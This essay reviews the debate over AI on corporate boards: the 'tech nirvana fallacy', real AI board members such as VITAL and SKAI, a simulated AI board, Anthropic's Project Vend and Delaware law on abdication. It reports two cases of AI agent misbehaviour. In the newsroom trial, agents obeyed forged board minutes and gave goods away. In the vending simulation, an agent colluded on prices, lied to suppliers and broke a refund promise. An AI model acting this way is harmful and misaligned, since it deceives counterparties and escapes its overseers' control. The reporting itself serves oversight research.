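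They also doubted that machines could handle people. After its scandal, Wells Fargo had to face congressional committees, lobby politicians and repair its reputation, though human social skill didn't obviously help the bank, which went through chief executives quickly. In disputes between shareholders, the parties hide what they want and change position as they negotiate. Enriques and Zetzsche thought this too volatile for AI to predict better than chance. They cited a forecast by Frey and Osborne that machines would be unable to match human social intelligence for "the next decade or two". As an example of progress, they gave Google's assistant making a barber's appointment.

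Advances in AI have made much of this argument outdated. The part about law is the most outdated, because it describes software that follows rules written in advance. A language model can read an incident report, weigh the mitigating facts, and explain why two similar cases deserve different responses. It can also hold a long conversation about what a shareholder really wants. The shortage of company-specific training data also matters much less now, for the same reason that Armour and Eidenmüller's similar point has weakened.

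The change is more limited on ethics. A board can usually use a model to identify plans that will look terrible, which is a large part of managing reputational risk. But a system that answers ethical questions well may still behave badly when it acts on its own. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI also still falls short on much ordinary freelance work.

The claim about random predictions was weak even in 2020. If a negotiation is too volatile for a machine to predict, human directors can't predict it either. Directors had an advantage because they could ask people questions, but AI can now do that too. The parties may still prefer a human mediator, since a large investor may want a promise from a person who can keep it or be blamed for breaking it. Smarter software won't necessarily change the investor's preference.

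Zetzsche restated the argument in 2025 in a set of slides that also carries Enriques's name. In them, Enriques and Zetzsche call AI "(for now?) stupid" and repeat that it handles ethics, incomplete law and political questions badly. They were right to allow that this may change, because a case for human boards that depended only on these limits would already be very weak.

### Software that suits its buyer

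Enriques and Zetzsche also describe a company as a bundle of relationships with investors, employees and others, which no contract can specify completely. Nobody can foresee every takeover bid or recession, and a contract that tried to cover them all would be enormously expensive and would leave the company little room to adapt. Somebody therefore has to decide later what the contracts leave open, and the board makes many of these decisions.

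The article treats these gaps as a feature of governance that technology can't remove. It is right that they will remain, but they show only that someone must decide later, and a capable AI could do that too. To explain why a human should decide, the article relies on the complexity of dealing with other humans, so the premise about gaps depends more on the state of technology than its place in the article suggests.

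Their point about conflicts of interest is much stronger. Suppliers know who decides which software a company buys, and they design their products to please that person. In most companies the head of technology reports to the chief executive or the finance chief. If managers choose the software that monitors them, it will reflect their interests. Armour, Enriques and colleagues had already argued in *Putting technology to good use for society* (2018) that the incentives of the people who design a firm's monitoring systems would become more important.

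Executive pay is an example. In many companies, a committee of independent directors sets the chief executive's pay with advice from consultants. Critics think this gives managers too much influence and produces excessive pay. Some scholars have suggested that AI could use all the relevant information to find the best package. They also suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would stop anyone from changing the package later.

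Suppose that a $10 million package would motivate the chief executive well enough, but the committee would accept anything up to $15 million. A mediocre consultant proposes $12 million. The company then replaces the consultant with excellent software that management helped to choose. The software analyses pay at every rival, estimates what the committee and the shareholders will tolerate, and proposes $14.9 million, with a justification for every component. Its analysis is much better than the consultant's, but the shareholders end up $2.9 million worse off. In Enriques and Zetzsche's terms, the software has found the perfect package that existing practices allow, but the package is perfect for the people who control the process rather than for the shareholders.

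This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. The software company Equilar already offered a score that compared an executive's pay and performance with those at similar companies. The score depends on which companies count as similar, and a comparison group of generous employers makes almost any executive look underpaid. The best pay package also depends on the company's plans, which the managers know better than anyone, so it is hard to design the software without the managers' help.

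The 2025 slides describe this as a catch-22. A company can get software that aligns its managers' interests with the shareholders' only if those interests already match, in which case it doesn't need the software.

The argument is good but has little direct evidence behind it. The 2020 article identified no smart-contract product for executive pay, so it could not show whether managers had bought a biased one. The closest evidence concerns human consultants, and it is mixed. Murphy and Sandino (2010) found that consultants recommended higher pay for the chief executive when they also sold other services to the company, as the argument predicts. But they also found higher pay when the consultants worked for the board rather than the executives, which does not fit the argument. Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker (2012) found that differences in governance quality explained much of the higher pay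 at companies that used consultants, and found no support for the claim that conflicted consultants raise pay. A conflict of interest gives managers a motive to choose bad software, but the damage depends on what else restrains them, so the word "bound", which the article often uses, is too strong.

The problem is also limited to the supervision of managers themselves, which they have reason to weaken. They have good reason to buy software that stops a loan officer from favouring friends, because they and the shareholders both want the loans repaid. According to the slides, technology can still reduce agency costs where interests are aligned in this way.

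### Better AI, same buyer

The conflict-of-interest argument doesn't require AI to be bad at anything. In the pay example, the shareholders lose more when the software is better. If a self-interested manager chose an incompetent system, some of its errors would help the shareholders. A very capable system makes few errors, so it gets closer to whatever the person in charge of it wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana*, the two authors' own summary, says that agency problems "cannot be coded away", and nothing that has happened to AI since 2020 refutes that.

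The conflict now enters when a company sets up the software, rather than when coders write it. Enriques and Zetzsche pictured coders who tailored a product to one company under its managers' direction. Today a company can start with a general-purpose model that its developer also sells to thousands of others, and the developer has little reason to please one chief executive. Enriques and Zetzsche anticipated something like this when they wrote that suppliers could more plausibly build a reputation for serving shareholders with standardised software than with tailored software. But somebody still has to write the model's instructions, connect it to the company's data and decide who sees the output. If managers do this, they can give an impartial model a task that favours them.

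Managers also control most of the information that reaches the board, with or without AI. Enriques and Zetzsche add that directors may become less suspicious when the information comes from a machine, an effect the slides call an "illusion of objectivity". Experienced directors know that a chief executive's presentation leaves things out, but they may forget that somebody also chose the software's inputs.

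### When no manager selects the AI

A company run entirely by AI would have no human executives to choose the software or profit from it. Enriques and Zetzsche concede this limit to their argument. They write that giving machines control of companies may solve the core problems of corporate governance, but that humans will have more pressing issues to worry about by then.

There are several stages before a corporation becomes fully self-driving. Under a reduced board, human directors would choose the AI. Some familiar conflicts of interest would disappear, including the one over executive pay, but the directors would have their own. Shareholders would use the AI's reports to judge the directors, so the directors would benefit from choosing a system that reports good news. If they relied on technical staff for a shortlist, or on the supplier to explain the product, those people's interests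 could also affect the choice. In a company with a dominant founder, the founder might choose the AI and have it favour the founder over the other shareholders.

Enriques and Zetzsche's key question, whether the person who selects or controls the technology has a conflict of interest, remains a good one for a reduced board, with directors and suppliers in place of executives. It no longer applies once no human selects or controls the system, for instance because each AI chooses its successor. Even then, it's not obvious that the agency problem would be solved. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, whose 2019 paper the article cites, compare the difficulty of specifying a machine's goals with the incompleteness of contracts between people. If a company misdescribes what it wants, a machine without any selfish motive may still do something its owners would hate. Enriques and Zetzsche therefore concede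 too much when they suggest that removing humans might remove the agency problem.

### Is the charge fair?

Demsetz objected to comparing reality with an ideal, but not all of the scholars whom Enriques and Zetzsche criticise do this. Hamdani and colleagues wrote only that algorithms "may become better on average" than individuals at governance decisions. They were comparing algorithms with human boards that often fail, and an algorithm could do better than those boards while still making many mistakes. They also cited an experiment in choosing directors by machine learning. Yermack's article is about what blockchains might do, and it discusses their weaknesses at some length, including the possibility that saboteurs could take over a blockchain that anyone can join.

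Enriques and Zetzsche seem to have noticed that they had overstated the opposing view. In the abstract of their March 2020 draft, they described the literature as predicting that technology could solve "all corporate governance problems for good". In the version published that November, they changed "all" to "a number of". The new wording is easier to defend, but it makes the opposing view look less like a nirvana fallacy.

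The charge fits particular steps in their opponents' reasoning. Hamdani and colleagues list "freedom from biases, and lack of side interests" among the reasons algorithms may do better, but the person who configured a program might have side interests even if the program has none. The charge also fits Petrin's fused board fairly well, although a thought experiment may make ideal assumptions as long as readers don't take it as a forecast.

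Critics of AI boards can commit the same fallacy in reverse by comparing real machines with ideal directors. Enriques and Zetzsche mostly avoid this. They accept that AI has to match humans, not be perfect, and that recurring scandals cast doubt on how well boards learn. But when they explain why boards are useful, they write that reputation and stock options give directors the incentives to act against bad managers. Later, when discussing remedies, they say that independent directors lack information and have imperfect incentives. Both statements may be true of the same directors, but the case for keeping them relies more on the first.

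The article also assumes that humans and AI will correct each other's weaknesses. This is a reasonable hope, and a human board with AI advice is the right comparison for an AI board because it is a realistic alternative. But directors might also defer to the software when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right, and the article gives no evidence on how often they would.

ECGI's *AI Directors and the Independence Illusion* criticises human boards more sharply. Company law has promoted independent directors for decades, although directors belong to the same social circles as the people they supervise. The article argues that if a machine could be more independent than any human, lawmakers must either welcome it or admit that they prefer socially embedded directors. This is a fair challenge to anyone who defends human boards because of their independence. But it is doubtful that a machine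 could be that independent. Even with no ties to the chief executive's friends, it could still depend on whoever chose and instructed it, which was Enriques and Zetzsche's original objection.

A fair comparison would therefore be between a somewhat clubby human board with AI advice and an AI board chosen by an interested party. Either could be better, depending on how well the company controls the selection. Enriques and Zetzsche have shown that the faults of human boards don't prove AI boards are better, but they have not shown that human boards are better.

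### Committees and disclosure

Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition between suppliers will be enough to solve the problem of software selection. Software markets tend to end up with a few dominant platforms, and suppliers have to please whoever signs the contract. Suppliers' concern for their reputations may not be enough either, since some auditors colluded with managers despite having reputations to protect.

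The authors prefer a board committee. By 2020, more companies were creating technology committees, but these mainly dealt with cyberattacks and operational failures. The authors want these committees, or an existing committee with the necessary knowledge, to also oversee negotiations with coders, review the design of important algorithms and perhaps have a say in what the company's own coders earn. They don't want the committee to choose the software itself, because managers would then have to go through part-time directors to get tools they need every day.

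This compromise leaves the initial choice of system with the managers whose conflict of interest caused the concern. It works only if the committee can recognise a biased system. In a McKinsey report that the authors cite, about 60% of directors claimed neutral or no competence in cybersecurity, and about 45% in digitisation. The authors also admit that reviewing an algorithm after the fact had limited value with the methods of the time. Their division of labour would need revising for a reduced board, because if no human managers are left to choose the system, the directors can't only oversee the choice.

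The other remedy is to make listed companies disclose, for example, whether they have a technology committee, whether any director is an expert, how they pay their coders, and how the board oversees the design and upgrading of software. Shareholders could then press companies that were falling behind. The proposal would not require companies to publish the code itself, because rivals would copy it and outsiders couldn't test it properly without the company's data.

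Beyond that, they advise lawmakers to wait, because companies differ, good practice had not yet emerged, and a rule adopted too early could prevent useful experiments. They particularly oppose licensing, because regulators would lack expertise and probably be slow and timid, and a system that learns could change after it passed the licensing test.

Armour and Eidenmüller agree with Enriques and Zetzsche that AI may change agency costs without reducing them. But their data governance committee is meant mainly to supply technical knowledge, whereas Enriques and Zetzsche worry more about conflicts of interest. Armour and Eidenmüller also expect company law to become more public and regulatory as AI spreads, because it will have to deal with harm to outsiders as well as disputes between managers and investors. Enriques and Zetzsche say little about outsiders, which makes it easier for them to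 recommend patience.

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, point out that the EU AI Act does not regulate boards directly but does create expectations that companies will oversee their AI systems, keep the systems' operation traceable and assess risks in advance. They argue that this unsettles courts' reasons for deferring to directors. A board may therefore face new demands even though lawmakers have not amended company law.

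None of these remedies settles whose interests the software should serve. Enriques and Zetzsche focus on whether managers will betray shareholders. Bruner (2020), in *Distributed Ledgers, Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of the Corporation*, raises the prior question of what corporations are for. Bruner thinks it plausible that ledgers will give shareholders a more direct role and that AI will leave human managers less to decide, but considers both outcomes more contingent than much of the literature suggests. People choose how to develop and deploy these technologies, and Bruner argues that they need a view of corporate purpose that comes from outside the technology. Even a director with no conflict of interest, choosing software to set executives' pay, would have to decide whether it should reward a higher share price, lower emissions or fewer redundancies.

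## What have AI board seats, simulated boards and AI-run businesses shown?

The debate over the tech nirvana fallacy began with very little evidence, because hardly any company had used AI in its boardroom in 2020. Since then, companies have given AI systems board seats, researchers have had human and AI boards discuss the same problem, and AI agents have run small businesses with real customers. These trials test different abilities. A system that argues well in a two-hour meeting may still ruin a shop over several months, and one that runs it profitably may be hard to supervise.

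### VITAL's veto

The earliest case dates from 2014, when Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that a program called VITAL had joined its board. The firm invested in treatments for age-related diseases, and VITAL searched data on life science companies to recommend investments. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described VITAL as the sixth member, with a vote on each investment. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* reported that the firm called VITAL an "equal member", but suggested that the appointment was an attempt to attract media attention.

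VITAL was legally only an observer, but the human members agreed not to invest in a company without its support. This gave it more power than a vote would have. With one vote in six, it could not have stopped an investment that the other five members wanted, but the agreement let it do so.

VITAL's power was still narrow. It could block an investment but could not make one, and the humans could end the agreement whenever they liked. *How forward-thinking boards are using AI* (Shekshnia and Yakubovich, 2025) calls it "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations the human directors weighed. Both descriptions can be true, since a board can refuse to invest without an analyst's support and still control its own money. To judge how much VITAL mattered, we would need to know how often it blocked deals that the humans wanted.

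VITAL's legal status therefore understated its power. The opposite can happen too, if a system has a vote but nobody's decision depends on it.

### An observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC), then the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates and worth about $238 billion, added an AI observer to its board in February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. The Abu Dhabi Media Office said in its announcement that the system, Aiden Insight, has no vote. It attended its first board meeting on 6 May 2024. In May 2025 IHC introduced a second version, which runs on the company's own premises, according to Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025).

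Aiden does more than observe. IHC told a newspaper that the system is deeply integrated with the company's internal data (Reddy, 2024, *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*). In a company release carried by Zawya, IHC said that Aiden works with executives as well as the board and has been "executing strategic tasks". That makes it look more like a member of staff than a director. If the same system helps executives carry out a strategy and then helps the board judge the results, it is partly reviewing its own work.

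The evidence of Aiden's influence comes mainly from IHC. After the first meeting, IHC (2024) credited Aiden with enabling the board to make well-informed decisions. This could be true, but outsiders can't check the claim without knowing what the directors would have decided on their own.

The choice of supplier also raises the question Enriques and Zetzsche would ask. The Emirati company G42 developed the first version with Microsoft, and Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both G42 and IHC. The customer was therefore not at arm's length from the supplier, though that doesn't show that the product was poor or biased.

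### A vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has announced that an AI system has a vote on its board. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elected the system, called SKAI, to the board on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), published a week later, describes SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. Its vote covers strategic, financial and governance decisions, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025). SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents.

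It is much less clear whether the vote is valid. Ospanov (2025) points out in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that Kazakhstan's company law allows only a natural person to be a director. In a written reply to an association of minority shareholders, the fund relied on the special law that governs it, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, answers that this provision determines who chooses the directors but not who is eligible. The general company law still applies wherever the special law has no different rule, and the special law has no rule on eligibility.

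Ospanov is more worried about the board's decisions than about the appointment itself. Those decisions include large borrowings and share sales, and a shareholder can go to court over one that breaks the law and harms its interests. Ospanov therefore advises investors who do business with the fund to consider asking for a written promise of compensation in case a court annuls a decision because of SKAI's participation.

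SKAI also faces a practical difficulty, because Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their work and SKAI depends on people to upload its documents and configure its participation. Ospanov asks who would sign its ballot in an absentee vote, where directors vote in writing without meeting. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings between its election and the end of 2025. Only five of the board's 21 meetings that year took place in person, so at least one of SKAI's six must have been an absentee vote, in which a person, or a procedure that people designed, turned its output into a ballot.

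Even if valid, SKAI's vote would rarely decide anything. The board acts by simple majority, and for most of that autumn SKAI sat with six humans, including the prime minister as chairman. If everyone voted, SKAI's vote would have changed the result only when the humans split three against three. It could also have influenced decisions by persuading other directors, but attendance figures aren't evidence of whether it did.

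The fund's descriptions of SKAI vary. It announced SKAI as an independent member, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI simply as a member and names four independent directors, all human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* calls it a "platform" used in the board's work. The fund also runs more than 35 AI agents in areas such as finance, procurement and legal support, and is combining them into a product called SKAI Assistant. It wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years. If managers prepare a proposal with one part of SKAI and another part votes on it, the second may well repeat the first one's mistakes, even if it is independent of the managers.

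SKAI still seems to have been on the board in spring 2026. KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from the Kazakh stock exchange, put the number of directors at eight, which is correct only if SKAI is counted. Kemelova's *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026) reports that President Tokayev criticised the fund on 1 December 2026 for bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards. His speech makes it harder to believe that SKAI transformed the fund's governance, but it isn't evidence that SKAI failed, because these problems are old and one AI director could hardly have fixed them in 14 months.

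### Six human boards and one AI board

None of these companies compared its AI with anything. Researchers at INSEAD and Wharton's Mack Institute, led by Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich, ran an experiment that did. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* describes the experiment, and Shekshnia and Yakubovich both discussed it in an interview with Stern (2026), published in *Aye, robot*.

Six boards consisted of human executives. A seventh consisted of AI chatbots, which followed normal board procedure and talked to one another without human help, using a shared memory system to keep track of the discussion. All seven boards received the same business case and agenda and held a meeting, which lasted two hours for the humans. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated each board on eight criteria:

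- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were to implement
- collective learning
- participation by directors
- use of facts
- fairness and inclusiveness of the process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human board on almost everything. Assessors found that the humans had "hesitated and circled around options", made little use of the papers they had received beforehand, and rarely turned a strategy into concrete targets. The chatbots quoted figures from the documents, noticed discrepancies between them, and agreed on next steps and contingency plans. They did worse at the informal and interpersonal side of governance, such as building trust.

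This is decent evidence that AI can hold a well-organised board discussion. It also supports the complaint that human directors don't read their papers. But a single AI board can't show how AI boards perform in general. If AI and human boards were equally good on average, the one AI board would come first out of seven by luck about 14% of the time. Scoring it on eight criteria doesn't help much, because the same assessors judged the same meeting, and a clear, orderly transcript probably raises several scores at once. One board also can't show whether the result came from the language model, the instructions or the memory system. The researchers could learn a lot by running the AI board 50 times, with different models and instructions, and looking at its worst meetings as well as its average ones.

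The scoring also favoured things that chatbots do well. Assessors could reward a decision for being specific and well argued, but no company carried it out, so they couldn't score its results. A confident plan to enter the wrong market might have scored higher than a hesitant discussion that ended in a decision to stay out. The AI assessors may also have given higher scores to prose like their own. The experiment didn't include a human board that used AI.

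Shekshnia and Yakubovich conclude that AI won't replace human boards but can already simulate discussions, test options and reveal blind spots. They mention a poll of 500 chief executives, 94% of whom thought that AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors, though a chief executive could think this and still prefer the advice of every other director.

In *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, Stadler and Reeves describe a year of working with a company's executive team, not its board, as it used AI in real meetings and made several strategic moves. They concluded that AI was a valuable team member because it differed from the humans. This supports mixed teams of humans and AI, but would count against a board made up of several copies of one model.

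### Running a business for months

A 2024 Cambridge experiment came closer than a single board meeting to testing how managers deal with the consequences of their decisions. It compared an AI chief executive with 344 people in a simulated business, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The AI outperformed the humans in most situations but coped badly with unexpected shocks such as a pandemic, and a virtual board dismissed it sooner than the humans, Entrepreneur reported. The result is little evidence of how an AI would handle a shock now, because the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, but it does show why average performance is a poor guide to whether a manager will keep the job.

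Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes a trial with real goods and money. For about a month, the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and did the other physical work.

The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It bought metal cubes because customers asked for them, then sold them for less than it had paid. It gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers, and for a while it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It also once claimed that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic wrote that it would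 not hire Claudius to run such a business.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and better tools and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic gave much of the credit to procedures it imposed on Claudius, which now had to research prices and delivery times before promising anything to a customer. Earlier, Claudius would agree to a low price without checking.

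Andon Labs has since moved on to a shop and a café, where human staff serve the customers. None of these businesses resembles a large company, since they have few products, no factories and no unions, and the people behind them could absorb every loss. But they do test whether an agent can keep its plans and accounts consistent for weeks, which the INSEAD and Wharton experiment did not. The errors of 2025 are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 would do, and a good board transcript does not show that a system can run a company.

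### Who kept watch?

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic appointed another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive over Claudius to keep it focused on profit. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Seymour approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. Anthropic suspected that the business had started to make money in spite of its chief executive. Both agents were versions of Claude, so Seymour probably shared Claudius's tendency to please customers. Petrin's fused board would have to avoid having supervisors that share the flaws of the agents they supervise.

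In a related trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, which Joanna Stern described in December 2025, Claudius and Seymour ran a vending machine in the newsroom. A journalist gave them forged minutes of a board meeting, which said that the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The agents accepted the minutes and made the goods free. A board's power over an AI manager depends on the manager's ability to tell the board's instructions from anybody else's. A chief executive who knows the directors personally rarely has this problem. Secure channels and signatures could solve most of it.

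Yakubovich told Stern that one mistake by an AI can escalate exponentially, and that a lot of future human work will consist of being in the right place to catch such mistakes. The trials so far show little about where that place is. The INSEAD and Wharton assessors judged a meeting after it had ended, and nobody had to interrupt the chatbots or reverse their decision. Anthropic and Andon Labs could see their agents' messages and change the agents' instructions at any time, whereas a part-time board of a large company would see far less.

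Such a board would need to check more than profit. Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending business for a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, then a record. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs read the logs and found that it had agreed prices with its competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. Directors who had set that objective and checked only the final balance would have seen a good result and missed the misconduct.

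## How much may a board lawfully hand over to AI?

Directors who gave an AI a profit target and then checked only its bank balance, as in the vending simulation, would be poor supervisors and might be breaking the law. A board may delegate most of a company's work, but it may not abdicate, which means unlawfully surrendering its authority. Judges developed this distinction in disputes about founders, chief executives and hired managers, so it applies to AI only by analogy. Those cases suggest that how much work a board delegates matters less than whether the directors remain free to say no.

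### Advice and binding decisions

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of the corporation and limits what the board may sign away. The Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024) reviews decades of disputes over what the section forbids.

The usual test comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, a 1956 case. Six shareholders with the right to choose eight directors, a majority of the board, agreed that the eight would vote as a bloc. If seven of the eight agreed, all eight had to vote that way; otherwise, an arbitrator would decide. The shareholders also promised to try to remove any director who disobeyed. The court struck down the agreement because it took away, "in a very substantial way", the directors' duty to use their own best judgment. A board that promised to obey an AI whenever its members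 disagreed would have much the same arrangement, with software as the arbitrator.

Courts have treated asking for advice differently from handing over a decision. In a 1969 case that Laster describes, a board let two officers decide whether to sell all of the company's assets, and on what terms, as long as they got more than a minimum price. The court rejected this because the officers' view of the company's interests might not be the board's. In a 2001 case, the court found no abdication when directors asked a financial adviser to recommend the ratio at which two companies would exchange shares but kept the decision for themselves.

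A board may ask an AI what the company is worth, who might buy it and at what price, and then follow the advice in every detail, but it shouldn't tell the AI to sell the company to anyone who offers more than $2 billion.

Lawmakers have previously expanded what a board may delegate. Courts had rejected deals in which the board agreed to let an appraiser set the price later. The legislature then amended the statute so that boards could tie the price of a merger or share issue to facts outside the agreement, including someone's later determination. If companies come to rely on AI valuations, lawmakers could plausibly pass a similar amendment.

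### The price of dismissing a manager

James Donald, the chief executive of DSC Communications, had a contract that made him responsible for the company's general management. He could treat himself as dismissed and collect up to $20 million in benefits if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably and the board didn't correct this. A shareholder named Grimes argued that the directors had signed away their authority.

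In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that a shareholder could sue directly over abdication but upheld the dismissal of this claim. The court reasoned that every business decision limits later ones. A board that decides to make bricks is less free to make bottles, and changing course may be expensive or even impossible, but the board hasn't abdicated. DSC's directors could still overrule Donald, the company's CEO, if they were willing to pay for it.

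The lower court had called the clause "ill-conceived" and assumed that a large enough payment could restrict a board in practice even if the contract left it formally free. A later case, involving the medical technology company Masimo, came closer to such a restriction. The company's chief executive was entitled to as much as $1 billion if just two directors lost their seats. In 2023 the Court of Chancery allowed a challenge to proceed because the threat of having to pay might have stopped the board from nominating new directors.

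The same reasoning would apply to an AI supplier's cancellation fee. A company that earns $500 million a year could pay a $20 million fee, even if its directors disliked doing so. A $1 billion fee might make the directors' right to cancel worthless, and a court could take that into account.

But even a board that can cancel the arrangement free of charge may be unable to keep the company running without its AI. Under *Grimes*, this dependence probably counts as the result of a legitimate business decision that makes it hard to change course, just as choosing to make bricks makes it harder to switch to bottles. The directors could therefore keep all the authority that Delaware law requires but have too little practical power to play a substantive role.

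### The Moelis litigation

Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014. The day before trading began, he and the company signed an agreement that barred the board from taking eighteen kinds of action without his prior approval. These included adopting a budget, paying a dividend, borrowing more than $20 million and replacing a senior officer. The board couldn't cancel the agreement. Moelis later sold enough shares to lose his voting majority, but he kept his approval rights. A shareholder sued in March 2023.

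Laster held in February 2024 that these rights, taken together, violated Section 141(a) and left a board that was "not really a board". The company had argued that every contract restricts a board, so a ruling against this one would endanger them all. Laster replied that courts could distinguish ordinary commercial contracts from agreements about how a company governs itself. A lender may forbid dividends to protect its loan, but Moelis's approval rights weren't tied to any loan or other business deal.

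A contract for accounting software is clearly commercial. A contract under which a supplier's AI makes the executives' decisions is more likely to count as governance, because Laster puts an agreement to manage a casino in that category. If such a contract required the AI's consent before the board could act, the AI would have a veto like Ken Moelis's. VITAL had a narrow veto of this kind in Hong Kong, but the investors could end the arrangement at any time, which would matter a great deal in Delaware.

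Agreements like Moelis's had become common, and the legislature responded within months. A new provision, Section 122(18), lets a corporation enter into governance agreements with its current or prospective shareholders despite Section 141(a). The old law still governs lawsuits that were pending at the time. The amendment doesn't obviously help an AI supplier that owns no shares. It might help a founder, who could now ask for a contract requiring the board to get the founder's consent before departing from the AI's plans. The founder would formally hold the veto, but in practice the board would usually follow the AI's plans.

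In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling against Moelis's company. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the shareholder lost because of laches, a defence against people who wait too long to sue. Almost nine years had passed since the agreement. The defence was available only because the court held that the agreement was at most voidable, meaning effective until somebody successfully challenges it, rather than void, meaning that it never had any legal effect. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the agreement wasn't void because the company could have reached the same result lawfully, for example by amending its charter.

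Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) points out that the court did not say whether the approval rights were valid in the first place. The court therefore reversed Laster's ruling without rejecting his account of Section 141(a).

Under the appeal ruling, a board's promise to obey an AI could remain in force for years if nobody challenges it promptly. However, when a charter takes powers away from the board, Section 141(a) gives them to the "person or persons" the charter names. If software isn't a person, a charter can't transfer the board's powers directly to it, and a promise to obey it might be void after all. The company would probably reply that its charter could have named a human who then followed the AI. Courts have not settled the point.

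A board might try to avoid the problem by keeping a right to override the AI. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) approved a settlement with a similar clause. The founders of an insurance business had approval rights like Moelis's. The settlement let the board act without their approval if it reasonably determined that its duties to the company required it, normally after giving the founders notice and a hearing. Laster noted that the directors still had less freedom than an independent board ordinarily has, because the founders could challenge in court whether the determination was reasonable.

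An override clause for AI could have the same weakness. If directors may reject a recommendation only when they can prove they have to, they have much less freedom than if they may reject it because they think it's a bad idea.

### Owning a decision

Most boards will ask an AI for advice, find the advice good, and get used to following it, without ever signing a promise to obey the AI. *Ownership and Trust* (Langenbucher, 2025) offers a framework for judging such cases under Delaware and German law.

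Directors may get help with a decision, but they must "own" it by forming a judgment and answering for it. In return, courts trust them with business decisions and don't hold them liable merely for judging badly. A more capable decision-maker can't take their place, because the shareholders didn't elect it.

Langenbucher argues that a board abdicates when it formally or effectively commits itself to follow an AI whatever it recommends, even if the AI can explain itself. Some scholars think that a board gives up its authority if it relies on a black box, a system whose reasons nobody can inspect. Langenbucher disagrees. Few directors know how a search engine ranks its results or how a satellite navigation device works, and nobody accuses them of abdication for using one. These tools contribute one element to a decision that the directors make themselves.

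To show what directors must do when they can't inspect an AI's reasons, Langenbucher gives the example of a drug company deciding whether to fund research based on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system. The directors need to know how reliable the predictions are, whether somebody can test them, what a test costs, and how much the company would lose if a prediction were wrong, but they don't need to know how AlphaFold arrived at a structure.

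Directors can make a much better decision without learning anything about how the AI works. Suppose that the research costs $40 million and a successful drug would be worth $200 million. The AI's past predictions were right 60% of the time, and half of the correct ones led to a drug. The chance of success is therefore 30%, and the expected gain is $20 million (30% of $200 million, minus the $40 million cost). If a laboratory can first check the predicted structure conclusively for $1 million, the company pays for the research only in the 60% of cases where the structure is right, and the expected gain rises to $35 million.

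This works because the AI has a track record and a laboratory can test its output. Directors have no such record or test to rely on when an AI recommends leaving the Brazilian market, which is the kind of decision boards exist to make. They could still check the facts behind the recommendation, ask for the best case against it, compare it with what they know about the business, and perhaps close one division before the rest. But it is harder to say when they would have done enough for the decision to count as theirs.

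Legal compliance is different because directors may not weigh the likely penalties for breaking the law against the extra profit. Langenbucher imagines a bank that uses a black box to decide who gets a loan. The bank removes sex and religion from the data, but the system may infer them from first names or from what people do on Saturdays. The directors may not just estimate the risk of unlawful discrimination and accept it. They need enough information to make sure that the bank obeys the law. Depending on how courts interpret the discrimination rules, removing the protected data might be enough, or the bank might be unable to use a black box at all.

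Langenbucher puts the two ideas together in a grid that indicates how closely courts should examine a decision:

| Type of decision | Directors mostly judge for themselves | Directors rely heavily on AI or other helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Business judgment | Least scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Legal compliance and similar matters | Intermediate scrutiny | Most scrutiny |

One board decision can fall into several categories. The bank's directors have wide discretion over whether to reorganise the lending department, but much less over whether its new system discriminates.

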